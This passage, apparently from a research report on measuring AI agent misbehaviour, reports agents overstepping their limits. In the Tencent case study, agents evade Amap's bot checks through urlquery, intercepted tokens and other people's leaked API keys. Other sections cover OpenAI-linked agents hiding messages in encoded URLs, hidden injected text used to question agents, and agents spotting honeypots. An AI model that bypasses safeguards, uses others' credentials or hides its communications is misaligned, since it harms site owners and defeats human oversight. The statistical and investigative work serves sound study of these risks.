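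Wang and colleagues had a better human sample, 56 students using their own computers. The students and seven agents did the same tasks, which were booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Each visitor received a unique web address, so the researchers could match every record to its source. Their detector caught all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial system caught one. The study included no scripts. Choudhary and colleagues compared agents doing ten web tasks with people solving CAPTCHAs in an existing dataset, so the difference in tasks may have made their agents easier to spot.

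In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three open-source agents with the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, which is a useful way to isolate the effects of the harness, the software around the model. But they sent only agents to their test site, as Pasquini and colleagues did. Reworr and Volkov report that human testers needed several seconds to reply, but do not give error rates for people and scripts.

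None of these studies measured a detector's error rates on all three groups (AI agents, people and scripts) in a honeypot that invites break-ins, so the false-positive rate and sensitivity of Palisade's two tests are unknown. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a small validation study, since Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that a honeypot like Palisade's costs about $8,000 to set up and $2,000 a year to run.

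## From counts to rates: base rates and selection effects

Palisade's honeypot flagged eight potential agents in its first 8,130,731 attempts. Some of those flags may be wrong, the honeypot may have missed other agents, and the agents that reached it may differ from those that didn't. Epidemiologists face the same problems when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and most of the methods for handling these problems come from epidemiology.

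### How many flags are right

The chance that a flag is right depends on three quantities. The base rate, π, is the share of attempts that agents actually make. The other two are the test's sensitivity, s, and its false-positive rate, f, both counted here per attempt. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(agent | flag) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The numerator is the share of attempts that are correctly flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged at all.

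Suppose that the false-positive rate, f, is one in a million. Over 8,130,731 attempts, the test would produce about eight false flags, as many flags as Palisade recorded, even if no agent ever visited. Now suppose that agents make one in every million attempts and that the test detects half of these. It would flag about four of the eight or so attempts by agents, along with about eight attempts that were not by agents, so only about a third of its flags would be correct.

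Nobody has measured f for this honeypot, but it could easily be one in a million. Scripts ignore the note, so most false flags would come from people. If people make one in 10,000 attempts, and one in 100 of those people obeys the note out of curiosity, f is one in a million. It can't be much higher, or there would have been more than eight flags. But it could be far lower, so the log is compatible with any number of agents from zero to eight.

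Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a similar problem for security alarms on a small computer network. The example assumes a million log records a day, 20 of them from real intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on one ordinary record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% are correct. Sensitivity matters much less, since lowering it from 100% to 70% in the first case only reduces the share of correct alarms from two-thirds to 58%.

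This problem remains even if honeypots have the very low false-alarm rate that Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect, because that rate concerns only whether a visit is suspicious. Agents may still be a tiny share of suspicious visitors, so a test that identifies them needs an extremely low false-positive rate.

### What a second test adds

Palisade's confirmed agents had to pass a time limit as well as the injection test. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call this the AND rule, because a case counts as positive only if both results are positive. If the two tests err independently, we can multiply their pass rates. Suppose the injection test behaves as in the example above, and a second test passes 60% of agents and 5% of other visitors. Only 30% of agents then pass both, but the false-positive rate drops to 5 in 100 million,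 and the share of flags that are correct rises from 33% to 86%.

If the errors are not independent, the gain can vanish. Suppose the second test also wrongly flags every non-agent that the injection test wrongly flags. The false-positive rate then stays at one in a million while the sensitivity falls to 30%, and only 23% of flags are correct. Adding the second test makes the result worse because it removes only agents from the flagged set.

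About 96% of all interactions are fast enough to pass Palisade's time limit, so if its errors were independent of the injection test's, adding it would leave only 24% of flags correct. The limit helps only because the two tests tend to wrongly pass different interactions. Scripts are fast but don't obey injected instructions, while people who obey them are usually slow. Fanshawe and colleagues explain that such negative correlation among non-cases (here, scripts and people) reduces false positives under the AND rule, which flags only interactions that pass both tests.

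Repeating a test can also help. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes a rare disease for which one positive result is negligible evidence, but many repetitions eventually give a reliable diagnosis. This works only if the results are independent given the patient's true condition. Palisade's follow-up question about the first US president doesn't meet this requirement, because anyone curious enough to obey the first note would probably answer the question too.

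### Correcting a count for errors

With known error rates, a researcher can work backwards from the share of attempts flagged, q, to the share that agents made. The flagged share is made up of true and false flags:

q = sπ + f(1 − π).

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two authors who published it in 1978:

π̂ = (q − f) / (s − f),

where the hat marks an estimate. Subtracting f removes the false flags, and dividing by s − f makes up for the agents that the test missed.

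The correction works well for common events. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it to estimate how many skills (add-on packages for AI agents) contain security vulnerabilities. A classifier with a sensitivity of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8% flagged 26.1% of the skills. The corrected figure was almost the same, at 26.5%, because the missed cases and the false flags nearly cancelled out.

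For Palisade's eight flags, the estimated number of attempts by agents depends almost entirely on the assumed error rates. The table gives this estimate, N × π̂, where N = 8,130,731 is the total number of attempts.

| Assumed false-positive rate | If the test finds 50% of agents' attempts | If it finds 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 267 |
| 0.5 per million | 8 | 131 |
| 1 per million | below 0 | below 0 |

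A negative number of attempts is impossible. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that such results arise when the assumed error rates are incompatible with the observed share. Here the negative figures could also be due to chance, since the log contains eight flags and 8.1 false ones would be expected at the assumed rate.

Measuring the error rates well enough would be difficult. By the 3/n rule, showing that f is below one in a million would take three million independent visits by non-agents without a single false flag. Edwards and colleagues give an example where the validation data were inadequate even though far less precision was needed. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction reduced this to 2.4%. But the false-positive rate came from only 32 uninfected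 women, one of whom had tested positive, and the standard error of the corrected figure was 3.7 percentage points. The error rates must also hold in the population under study. A honeypot's false-positive rate among office volunteers, for example, may differ from its rate among people who break into servers.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) partly avoided this problem when searching police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. At a base rate near one in a thousand, any false-positive rate much above zero makes the corrected count meaningless. The study therefore applied the correction only within a narrower group of reports, in which apparent cases were about a thousand times as common. A honeypot operator could similarly select the visits in which the visitor reacted to prose in some way and check a sample of them by hand. The estimate would not cover agents that ignored the prose.

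When a test flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, had this problem and concluded that a flag rate near zero gives no information about the true rate. Palisade's honeypot had the same problem after December 2025, when more than four million further attempts brought no new detections. The 95% upper limit on agents' share of these attempts is about 1.5 per million if the test detects half of agents' attempts, and 25 per million if it detects 3%.

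### Attempts, sessions, agents and operators

These calculations treat each attempt as a separate case, but many attempts can come from the same source, which makes attempt counts hard to interpret. An attempt is a single try at logging in or using a service. A session is one run of an agent on one task, and may include thousands of attempts on many machines. An agent is a particular combination of model, harness and instructions. One agent can run many sessions, and one operator can run many agents. If an operator tells an agent to steal passwords and runs it a thousand times, the log may contain 20,000 attempts that all result from one person's decision.

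The choice of unit can greatly change a rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations during testing. These occurred in 10 of 122 runs and came mainly from one agent's sustained line of activity. The 10 runs are 8% of the total, but they are not independent evidence of how agents behave, particularly because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

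A test's sensitivity must also be measured in the same unit as the count it corrects. *Catching One in Five* measured how many kinds of failure its checker could recognise, but the count it corrected was of individual conversation turns, so its corrected figures are only rough. The same mismatch could easily arise in a honeypot. If an agent makes 200 attempts in a session and obeys the planted note once, the test has detected 100% of the sessions but 0.5% of the attempts.

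A researcher estimating a propensity would naturally count sessions in which the agent had an opportunity to misbehave, while one judging how many criminals have taken up AI agents would count operators. Honeypots record neither directly, and network addresses are a poor substitute for both.

### Small samples

Suppose that a researcher somehow established that none of Palisade's three confirmed agents had misbehaved. If each agent misbehaves with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of n agents does so is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the general formula, which in this case is

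u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

where u is the upper bound. For three agents it is 63%, so a clean record would still be compatible with agents that misbehave more often than not. For all fourteen potential agents it is 19%.

The 19% bound is too low, because the fourteen detections came from only seven addresses. If each address represents one independent case, the bound rises to 35%. Lowering it to 5% would require 59 independent agents with no misbehavior, and 1% would require 299. If one of the three confirmed agents had misbehaved, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 91%.

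### Exposure and propensity

More detections would narrow these bounds, but they would not make a log's totals a measure of propensity. The expected number of misaligned acts in a log is

C = N × e × p × d.

Here N is the number of sessions that agents run anywhere, and e is the chance that a session encounters the bait. The propensity, p, is the chance that an agent takes the bait without authorisation after encountering it, and d is the chance that the honeypot records the act and the researcher identifies it correctly. The researcher can read only C from the log.

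Consider two models, with perfect detection for both (d = 1).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of meeting the bait | 0.1% | 5% |
| Sessions that meet the bait | 90 | 500 |
| Propensity | 10% | 2% |
| Expected misaligned acts in the log | 9 | 10 |
| Acts per 10,000 sessions | 1 | 10 |

Model A takes the bait in 10% of the sessions where it meets it, and model B in 2%. Model A is therefore five times as likely to take the bait, but raw counts make model B look worse because it has more acts in the log. Dividing by each model's total number of sessions increases the error, making model B look ten times as bad as model A. To get the correct rates, the researcher needs to divide by the number of sessions that met the bait.

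Small counts are much more informative when the number of exposures is known. Chance alone could easily produce a difference between counts of 9 and 10, but the rates for 9 acts in 90 exposures and 10 acts in 500 are clearly different, with 95% intervals of roughly 5–18% and 1–4%.

Injection tests are known to detect some models' sessions more often than others', which can distort the ranking further. If the test detects 3% of model A's sessions and 60% of model B's, the expected counts become 0.3 and 6.

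A honeypot can record some exposures directly. If a visitor lists the contents of a folder and the list includes a password file, the visitor has been exposed to the bait whether or not it opens the file. Dividing the number of visitors that opened the file by the number that saw it gives a rate without any estimate of N or e. But the rate applies only to visitors that reached the folder, and it still includes agents whose operators told them to steal passwords.

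To compare models in this way, the keeper must also know which model made each visit. Pasquini and colleagues' method identifies the right model about 90% of the time among 15 models, but its attributions to rare models can be much less reliable. Suppose a popular model makes 900 visits and the method misattributes 90 of them, spread evenly across the other 14 models. Each of those models is then credited with about six visits it didn't make. If a rare model made only six visits, about half of the visits attributed to it would be wrong.

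If the exposure rates are known, a researcher can weight each act by 1/e. Model A's nine acts then stand for 9,000 in 90,000 sessions, and model B's ten stand for 200 in 10,000, which again gives 10% and 2%. Edwards and colleagues used similar weights because 19 of the 244 women in their example had refused the HIV test, and those who refused tended to be younger and better educated. The adjustment only raised the result from 2.4% to 2.5%. It would matter far more for honeypots, where the great majority of sessions never reach the bait. Weighting assumes that the sessions that reach the bait resemble those that don't, at least among agents with the same model and kind of task, and it can't represent agents that had no chance of reaching the bait.

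### Selection effects in honeypot logs

At least five selection effects make the agents in a honeypot's log unrepresentative of agents in general. Researchers could partly correct for each effect, but most of the corrections require data they don't have.

| Selection effect | Data that would help | What would remain uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Where the bait is | Decoys on many networks; model providers' counts of sessions that contacted them | Networks without decoys |
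| Which tasks lead there | Providers' counts of sessions by type of task | Tasks that never lead to the bait |
| Which agents avoid it | Providers' records of visits that ended early | Agents running on private hardware |
| Which incidents get published | Complete logs, including periods without detections | Incidents nobody noticed |
| Laboratories' own test runs | Times and network addresses of the tests | Tests that nobody knew were online |

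Placement has a large effect even on which simple scanning programs are recorded. Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, compared three network telescopes, which are sets of unused addresses that record any traffic they receive. Two were conventional blocks of addresses, and the third consisted of 336 machines rented from five cloud companies. In April 2025 the telescopes detected 941,000 scanners, but only 0.60% of these appeared in all three. Part of the mismatch is due to size, since the largest telescope had more than ten million addresses. The choice of cloud company also mattered, as machines rented from the same company shared somewhat more of their visitors than machines rented from different companies in the same region. Palisade's ten addresses are a very small sample by comparison, though a wider one need not be expensive, since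 the 336 machines cost about $79 a day.

An outside list of attacks can show how many attacks a set of honeypots misses. *A Data-driven View on Methods to Detect Reflective Amplification DDoS Attacks Using Honeypots* (2023) compared honeypot records with a list from a company that defends websites against floods of traffic. The honeypots detected at most 11% of the attacks on the list. No comparable list exists for AI agents, and model providers are the obvious source.

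An agent's task affects both whether it meets the bait and what it does next. Suppose that 2% of all sessions are security tests, in which agents take the bait 10% of the time, and that in other sessions they take it 0.5% of the time. The average over all sessions is 0.7%. But if security tests make up 90% of the sessions that reach the decoy, the average among visitors is about 9%. If the provider disclosed its mix of tasks and a researcher could tell which kind of task each visit came from, the researcher could reweight the log.

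Changes in how often agents avoid honeypots can make a count rise or fall even when the agents' propensities haven't changed. *Honeyval* (2026) tested hacking agents on decoy web applications and found that they recognised decoys with fixed, rule-based replies at very high rates. Decoys that used a language model to write their replies fooled them much more often. A keeper who switched from fixed replies to generated ones might record more activity from the same agents. Counts can also fall because agents get better at recognising honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacking agent identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt included specific clues, and 19% when it didn't. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that once a popular harness includes such a technique, everyone who uses the harness has it immediately. The resulting fall in the count could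 look like a sudden improvement in behaviour.

Published incidents are a subset of those that somebody noticed. Sysdig's reports on two marimo intrusions are valuable as case studies, but they don't include the number of break-ins Sysdig examined, so they can't provide a rate. Palisade's running totals are more useful for estimating one because they include the millions of attempts that produced no detection. Even complete reporting would miss incidents that the victims overlooked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents that broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted had not detected the activity.

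Those intrusions also show how a laboratory's tests could end up in somebody else's honeypot. The agents were supposed to be working in a sealed environment, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. One run scanned about 9,000 outside targets. If one of the targets had been a honeypot, its log would have recorded an attack by an unreleased model running without the safeguards the company adds to its public products. The log might have contained nothing to distinguish that attack from one by an agent in ordinary deployment. In the AISI tests, one agent used Tor, which would have hidden the institute's address.

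A laboratory could supply the times and network addresses of its tests so that honeypot keepers could exclude them from their counts. But it can do this only for tests it knows reached the internet. In the Anthropic cases, neither the company nor its evaluation partner knew about the internet connection until a later review. Keepers would therefore need to store their logs and revise old counts when new information arrived.

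### Matching logs with providers' records

The most useful correction would come from matching a honeypot's log with the records of the companies that serve the models. The keeper would give a provider the decoys' addresses and the dates when they were online. The provider would search its sessions for those addresses and return, for each model:

- the total number of sessions with internet access
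- the number that contacted a decoy, and how many of these displayed the bait
- the number that took the bait
- the kind of task that the operator had given
- whether the session was a test

The first two items give N and e. With the rest, the researcher can estimate p separately for ordered and unauthorised acts, and leave out tests. Comparing the provider's list with the honeypot's log would also give d, by showing which known visits the keeper had missed. It could reveal false positives too, although a flagged visit that one provider could not find might have come from another provider's model.

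Companies already run searches on this scale. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic describes scanning about 481 million transcripts, most from its own tests and training, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Searching for a short list of known decoys would be much simpler, but the search would still need checking, because an earlier search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

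Providers and operators can also measure some kinds of misbehaviour without a decoy. *Wink* (2026) describes running classifiers on 10% of a coding agent's daily traffic, about 8,000 sessions. The classifiers found misbehaviour in about 29% of a fixed baseline set of sessions. Most of it was mundane, such as failing to follow instructions or making faulty tool calls, and not comparable to stealing passwords. But the team could calculate a rate directly because it also had the sessions without misbehaviour.

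Both sides have reasons not to share data. A provider that reports its own models' misconduct risks embarrassment, and its customers may object to searches of their sessions. A keeper who hands over a list of decoys must trust the provider to keep it out of future training data, because later models might otherwise recognise the addresses. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange that would collect signals about attacks by AI agents from model providers and cloud companies. Such a body could match the data and publish only the totals.

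Matching would not work for models that people run on their own hardware, because no company holds a record of the sessions. That gives attackers good reason to choose these models, so the agents whose exposure is hardest to measure may also be the ones most often used for crime.

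## Contact with a running fleet of unknown agents

In October 2026 a group of independent researchers called Swarmchasers found AI agents trying to get round the defences of a Chinese map service. The group planted an offer of help where the agents might read it, and questioned the agents that replied. Two days after the group published its full report, Tencent, which ran the agents, said publicly that it had not intended some of their behaviour. This case is unusual because people who run honeypots can rarely question the agents that visit and almost never hear from the operators.

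### How the agents came to light

The researchers found the agents in the public reports of urlquery.net, a website that checks suspicious web addresses by opening them in its own browser and running any code on the page. According to FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026), one of the researchers had built a program to analyse these reports before the group met at a hackathon on 3 October. The program showed that Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba, had become the site that urlquery scanned most often.

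*We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) traced the scans to agents on Tencent's cloud platform. These agents made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap between 28 September and 8 October. Most were looking up everyday facts, such as which entrance to a zoo most Amap users navigate to. TMTPost's *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了* points out that anyone with an ordinary browser could read the answer on Amap's page. The agents didn't have one, and Amap's bot checks blocked them.

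They then tried several ways round the checks. They packed small programs into web addresses and had urlquery's browser run them. They also sent requests through translation and page-reading services, intercepted security tokens from Alibaba's anti-bot software, and probed servers that Alibaba had not opened to the public. Some used Amap keys that other people had left exposed in public code. These keys are credentials that let a program request map data. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты Tencent начали искать входы в зоопарки, а закончили чужими API-ключами*, says that seven scan reports contained such credentials. One company's key and security code returned real information about places. Other keys failed because they worked only on certain websites or had used up their quota.

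Most attempts failed. By the evening of 5 October the researchers had counted 2,599 submissions to urlquery, which sent at least 35,300 requests to Amap. According to TMTPost's summary, 1,676 of the requests, or about 5%, received a success code, and many of those returned only a CAPTCHA. Nearly all the answers came through Jina, a service that fetches web pages and returns their text. On 4 October the agents used it 14 times for seven places, and the researchers saw five answers. One was that 71% of users went to the north gate at Chengdu Zoo. According to the Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), the researchers found no evidence of a breach of Amap's main anti-bot safeguards and couldn't tell whether any agent had read the answers it obtained.

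### The hidden offer

Swarmchasers published a preliminary report on 4 October, while the agents were still running. The researchers later noticed a message, in one of the online drop boxes where the agents had been storing results, that suggested agents had read the report. So they added text to the report's web page that people could not see but an agent fetching the page would read.

The text advertised a free service that would look up data on the web by passing requests to an AI agent that could operate a computer. Eicher and colleagues ran the service together with a Claude agent and used it to ask visitors about their tasks, surroundings and operator. The advertisement was partly true, since an AI agent did help provide data, but it was deceptive about who ran the service and why. The researchers later admitted the deception and closed the service.

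The first message came on 7 October, and ten had arrived by the next morning. They may have come from fewer than ten agents, because the same agent could write more than once. In one published conversation, an agent wrote twice within an hour and a half.

The researchers began that conversation by asking, in Chinese, which model the agent was and whether it was communicating with other agents. The agent answered neither question and said it was an automated research agent checking a public fact about a map, with nothing sensitive involved. The researchers then gave it the data it wanted and asked about the computer it was running on, telling it to leave out any keys or passwords. They suggested commands to run, including one that lists every running process.

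The agent thanked them and wrote that the data matched what it had obtained through an "independent channel". It said it was running in a restricted Tencent sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no direct internet connection. But it declined to give details of its processes, routes or network configuration, citing security.

According to TMTPost, most agents refused when the researchers asked them to run particular commands. They were more forthcoming when the researchers wrote in Chinese and offered help. All the agents said they were in a sandbox, but some thought they were taking a test and others thought they were answering a user's question. Some repeatedly stressed that they did not touch sensitive data, and the researchers suspected that this came from their standing instructions. One agent asked about Mochou Lake Park, waited 45 minutes without a reply and then found the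 answer in a cached page.

An agent that wrote to the service was not necessarily misbehaving, because looking up a fact through a free service is a normal step in a research task unless the operator has forbidden it. The evidence of rule-breaking came from the public scan reports, and the bait mainly gave the researchers a way to ask questions. The bait also showed that an agent can be careless about one rule and careful about another. If the "independent channel" was one of the workarounds, the agent that went round Amap's defences also protected the details of its operator's network. A single score for willingness to break rules would hide this difference.

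The offer may also have changed what the agents did next. An agent that got its answer from the researchers no longer had a reason to try a leaked key, so the scan reports from the last two days may understate what the agents would have done without the offer.

### Where each conclusion came from

The public records, the bait and the agents' own statements support different conclusions.

| Conclusion | Source | Main weakness |
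|---|---|---|
| Agents tried to get round Amap's defences | Public scan reports | Some records expire, so the counts are minimums |
| The agents ran on Tencent Cloud | Network details in the scan reports and drop boxes | Tencent also rents its cloud machines to customers |
| Some agents acted on the hidden text | Messages to the bait | Nobody knows how many agents read the text and ignored it |
| Most agents refused to run commands | Replies to the bait | Few conversations, and the wording affected the replies |
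| The agents were taking a test | Agents' statements, and later Tencent's | The agents disagreed with one another |
| The model was Claude | Agents' statements and their labels on scans | The style of their code resembled other models |
| The agents did not coordinate | No sign of it in public records | A private channel might leave no public trace |

The agents had found the service through a page about the fleet, so their statements may repeat or react to what they read there. For example, the preliminary report had already linked the fleet to Tencent, which makes the agent's mention of a Tencent sandbox much weaker evidence.

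### Who ran the agents, and which model they used

The network evidence pointed to Tencent before the company commented. Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong had created all 17 of the drop boxes that the researchers examined. The agents' direct requests also carried the name of an intermediate server, "hysandbox-ats". In August Tencent had obtained a security certificate for web addresses containing "hysandbox", and "HY" is a prefix Tencent uses for its Hunyuan models. FintecDaily cautioned that none of this proved that Tencent operated the agents. That was fair, but the server name is better evidence than the servers' location, because an outside customer would have been less likely to use a system with that name.

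Tencent did not officially answer the researchers' questions before publication. An anonymous source close to the company told them that a team separate from Hunyuan had been testing how well other companies' models browse the web, and that the project had ended. Tencent's public statement on 16 October, reported by The Straits Times, largely matched this account. It said that the agents were evaluating third-party models and that the activity did not come from Hunyuan. Tencent also said that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination, and that it was tightening its network controls and its monitoring of agents. Alibaba declined to comment.

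Tencent's statement identifies the operator but not the model. Some agents told the researchers they were Claude, and a few said they were running in Claude Code. About 19% of the labels that agents attached to their scans contained the word "claude". But the researchers thought the agents' code looked more like Hunyuan's or that of GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. If Tencent's denial is accurate, the model was not Hunyuan. GLM would fit both the code and the description "third-party", but Claude is also a third-party model.

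Eicher and colleagues think the agents were probably mistaken about being Claude. FintecDaily calls the claim a lie, but there is no evidence that the agents knew otherwise. As TMTPost notes, some other models also call themselves Claude, and the harness could be responsible if its instructions told the model that it was Claude Code.

### Why the researchers called it a fleet

Eicher and colleagues chose the word "fleet" over "swarm" because they found no evidence that the agents coordinated in real time. The OpenAI agents on the German wiki, by contrast, had left messages for each other. Up to 14 of the Amap agents worked at once, and they used similar methods, but agents with the same model, tools and type of question could easily find the same workaround independently.

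Several agents firmly denied belonging to a fleet. This is weak evidence either way, since an agent working alone in a sandbox might have no way to know that others were running. Tencent's internal review is better evidence because the company presumably had access to the agents' full records, though it did not publish them.

### What the case shows about propensity

The case is good evidence that some agents, when a website blocks them during a harmless task, will try to bypass the block and even use somebody else's credentials. It is less clear that every such attempt was misaligned, because the researchers never saw the agents' instructions and had to reconstruct the questions from the programs. An operator testing browsing skills might have told the agents to find the answer by any available means. Antipov notes that nobody outside knows whether the agents had permission to use the keys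 they found.

Tencent called the behaviour unintended, which supports calling it misaligned more than anything in the published accounts of Palisade's or Sysdig's visitors does. But the company did not specify which acts it meant, and it had an obvious interest in saying that it had not planned them. Swarmchasers' definition of "rogue" is also broad, covering both agents that act outside their intended scope and agents that complete a task in an unintended way. An operator who hadn't thought of an agent reading a cached copy of a page might still have accepted it, but using a company's leaked key and security code is much harder to excuse.

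The case doesn't provide a rate of misbehaviour, because the number of well-behaved runs is unknown. By 4 October the scan reports covered at least 216 places. If Tencent ran one agent for each place, every agent turned to urlquery. If it ran 20 for each place and only one of the 20 did so, the share falls to 5%, but the public record could look the same. An agent that met a CAPTCHA, stopped and reported that it could not find the answer would have left no trace on urlquery, and neither would one that got round the block through a service without a public log. Counting the missing runs could therefore raise or lower the rate.

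The number of attempts doesn't show how many agents were involved. On 4 October alone, the agents made 1,810 queries covering 213 places. That was roughly two-thirds of the 2,818 attempts that the researchers eventually recorded. The average of more than eight queries per place that day suggests persistence, but either a few agents or many could have made them. The concentration on one day may simply reflect when Tencent scheduled its tests.

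Applying the findings to agents in ordinary use would also be risky. Amap blocked the agents' direct route to the answer, so nearly every run probably included a strong temptation to look for another. A customer's agent may meet such an obstacle only occasionally. The fleet may also have contained several models with different propensities, since Tencent referred to third-party models in the plural.

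TMTPost argues that the behaviour probably reflects the models' own habits, because an evaluation, unlike training, does not reward a model for finding shortcuts. This is reasonable for the eleven days, but the models' developers may have rewarded similar shortcuts during earlier training, so the argument does little to explain where the habits came from.

Tencent could probably calculate the missing rate from its own records, which should show how many agents Amap blocked and how many of those stopped or asked for help. Separate figures for cached pages, anti-bot workarounds and leaked credentials would be more useful than a single total, because these differ so much in seriousness.

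### Agent messages in public indexes

Researchers can also recover agents' activity without offering them anything. Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* describes how the security company found about 1,000 further messages that it connects to the OpenAI agents from the German wiki. The agents had encoded the messages in web addresses for services such as httpbin, which decode the text in an address and display it as a page. These services store nothing, but many of the addresses had ended up in backlink indexes, which record links between websites. Zenity found them by searching the indexes for sites that the agents were known to have used.

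Most of the messages contained a single labelled link to data the agents needed. Some listed several routes to the same data, so that an agent could try another if one was blocked. Zenity attributes the majority of the messages to the wiki agents because they share the same targets, outside services and style of label. About a third concerned targets that the original investigation didn't mention, such as the results of a South African cycle race, and Zenity treats their connection to the wiki agents as unconfirmed. A few dozen were bare tests with nothing to identify who wrote them.

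Zenity's search could not influence the messages because they already existed, whereas Swarmchasers' offer may have affected what the agents did and wrote. However, Zenity could not ask the agents anything, and its method finds only chains of links that begin with one of the encoding services. The scan reports on urlquery have a similar bias. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники в США відстежують китайський «флот агентів» зі штучним інтелектом*, observes that much of the known agent activity was easy to find because the agents reused the same methods and hardly tried to hide. Both collections would under-represent agents that used less familiar methods or covered their tracks.

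*The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the activity of the OpenAI-linked swarm as fully traceable through public records, but "fully" is probably too strong. An index normally records an address only after finding a link to it on another page. Zenity could not find the pages that linked to these messages, and suspects that those pages are other message boards that nobody has discovered.

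## From an act to a disposition

Without a statement like Tencent's, someone running a honeypot can't tell whether an agent that used a planted password disobeyed its operator or did what the operator asked.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, sets three conditions for an aligned action. The action must serve the user's instruction and not some other directive, it must have no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and it must be reasonable to see it as a step towards the user's task. A clumsy or unsuccessful action can still meet them. All three depend on what the user wanted or allowed, which a honeypot does not record. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which covers 20,574 real coding sessions, counts misalignment only where there is an instruction or expressed intention to compare the agent's work with. A honeypot keeper who followed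 that rule could not count any act as misaligned from the log alone.

### Five explanations for one act

There are at least five reasons why an agent might take a planted password.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What a honeypot log holds |
|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered it | The task that the operator set | Hints, such as a systematic search for things to sell |
| The instructions allowed it or were unclear | The full instructions, including automatic messages from the harness | Nothing |
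| The agent misread the situation | Its reasoning, and replays with the facts corrected | At most a stray remark in a command or message |
| Someone else's text steered it | Everything the agent had read | Only the text that the honeypot displayed |
| It knowingly exceeded its instructions | Clear limits, and reasoning that shows it understood them | The act, and whether it continued after a warning |

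When an agent exploits a decoy that resembles what criminals look for, the obvious explanation is that someone told it to. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes a hacktivist with stolen access keys, several people seeking money and a state espionage operator, all of whom used AI in campaigns against multiple victims. Agents working for any of them would routinely take a planted password.

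Unclear instructions are harder to detect, even for someone who has the agent's messages, because agents often don't mention that they had to choose between readings. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes five cases with ambiguous or self-contradictory instructions. One instruction was to "clear" notifications, which could mean archiving, deleting or resolving them. No model pointed out the problem to the user in any of the five cases, and any model that chose the safer reading did so by luck.

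An agent steered by someone else's text may also look competent. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents that came across useful hints and unrelated directives while working at a command line. In a substantial fraction of trials, the agent both finished the user's task and carried out the unrelated directive. So a visitor that works efficiently towards some goal of its own may still have taken the password because a web page told it to. Honeypot keepers can add to this problem if their server displays a planted note to detect agents and also holds a password file, because the note may change what an obedient visitor does with the file.

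To tell whether an agent misunderstood its limits or knowingly exceeded them, a researcher needs to judge the agent's understanding as well as its act. *AM-Bench* (2026) grades understanding and act separately, with three questions about whether the agent understood the situation and its consequences and one about whether it justified itself. In one case, an agent ignored an email requiring everyone to use a system's main web interface and instead assigned work in bulk through a programming interface. It justified itself but passed only two of the three questions on understanding, so its reasoning counted as partial.

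### When most takers are obeying orders

A small number of agents whose operators ordered an attack can account for most of the acts in a log. For example, 10,000 agents might find a planted key. If the operators of 5% of them have ordered an attack, and these agents take the key 90% of the time, they account for 450 of the thefts. The other agents have harmless tasks and take the key 2% of the time, which adds only 190.

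| | Agents | Take the key |
|---|---|---|
| Under orders to attack | 500 | 450 |
| On other tasks | 9,500 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 640 |

Of the 640 takers, 450 were obeying orders, or 70%. In general, if a share π of the visitors is under orders, and a and b are the rates at which agents with and without orders take the bait, the obedient share of takers is

πa / (πa + (1 − π)b).

At these rates, if more than about 2.2% of visiting agents are under orders, most of the agents that take the bait are following orders. The share of visitors under orders is probably far higher than 2.2% on an exposed server.

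The keeper sees only that 6.4% of visitors took the key, more than three times the rate among agents without orders. The overall rate can also change without any agent behaving differently. If the share of visitors under orders doubles to 10%, the overall rate rises to 10.8%, and the keeper might conclude that agents had become much less trustworthy.

A keeper who knew π and a could remove the obedient agents by calculation:

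b = (q − πa) / (1 − π),

where q is the share of all visitors that took the key. But small errors in π have large effects. If the keeper in this example believed that 4% of visitors were under orders, the estimate of b would be 2.9% instead of 2%. At 6% it would be 1.1%, and just above 7% it would fall to zero. Nobody knows the share of agents under orders at any public honeypot to within a few percentage points.

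Even a correct value of b would not measure how often agents knowingly disobey, because the 190 agents that took the bait without orders would include some that misread the situation, some that followed injected text and some that had vague instructions.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

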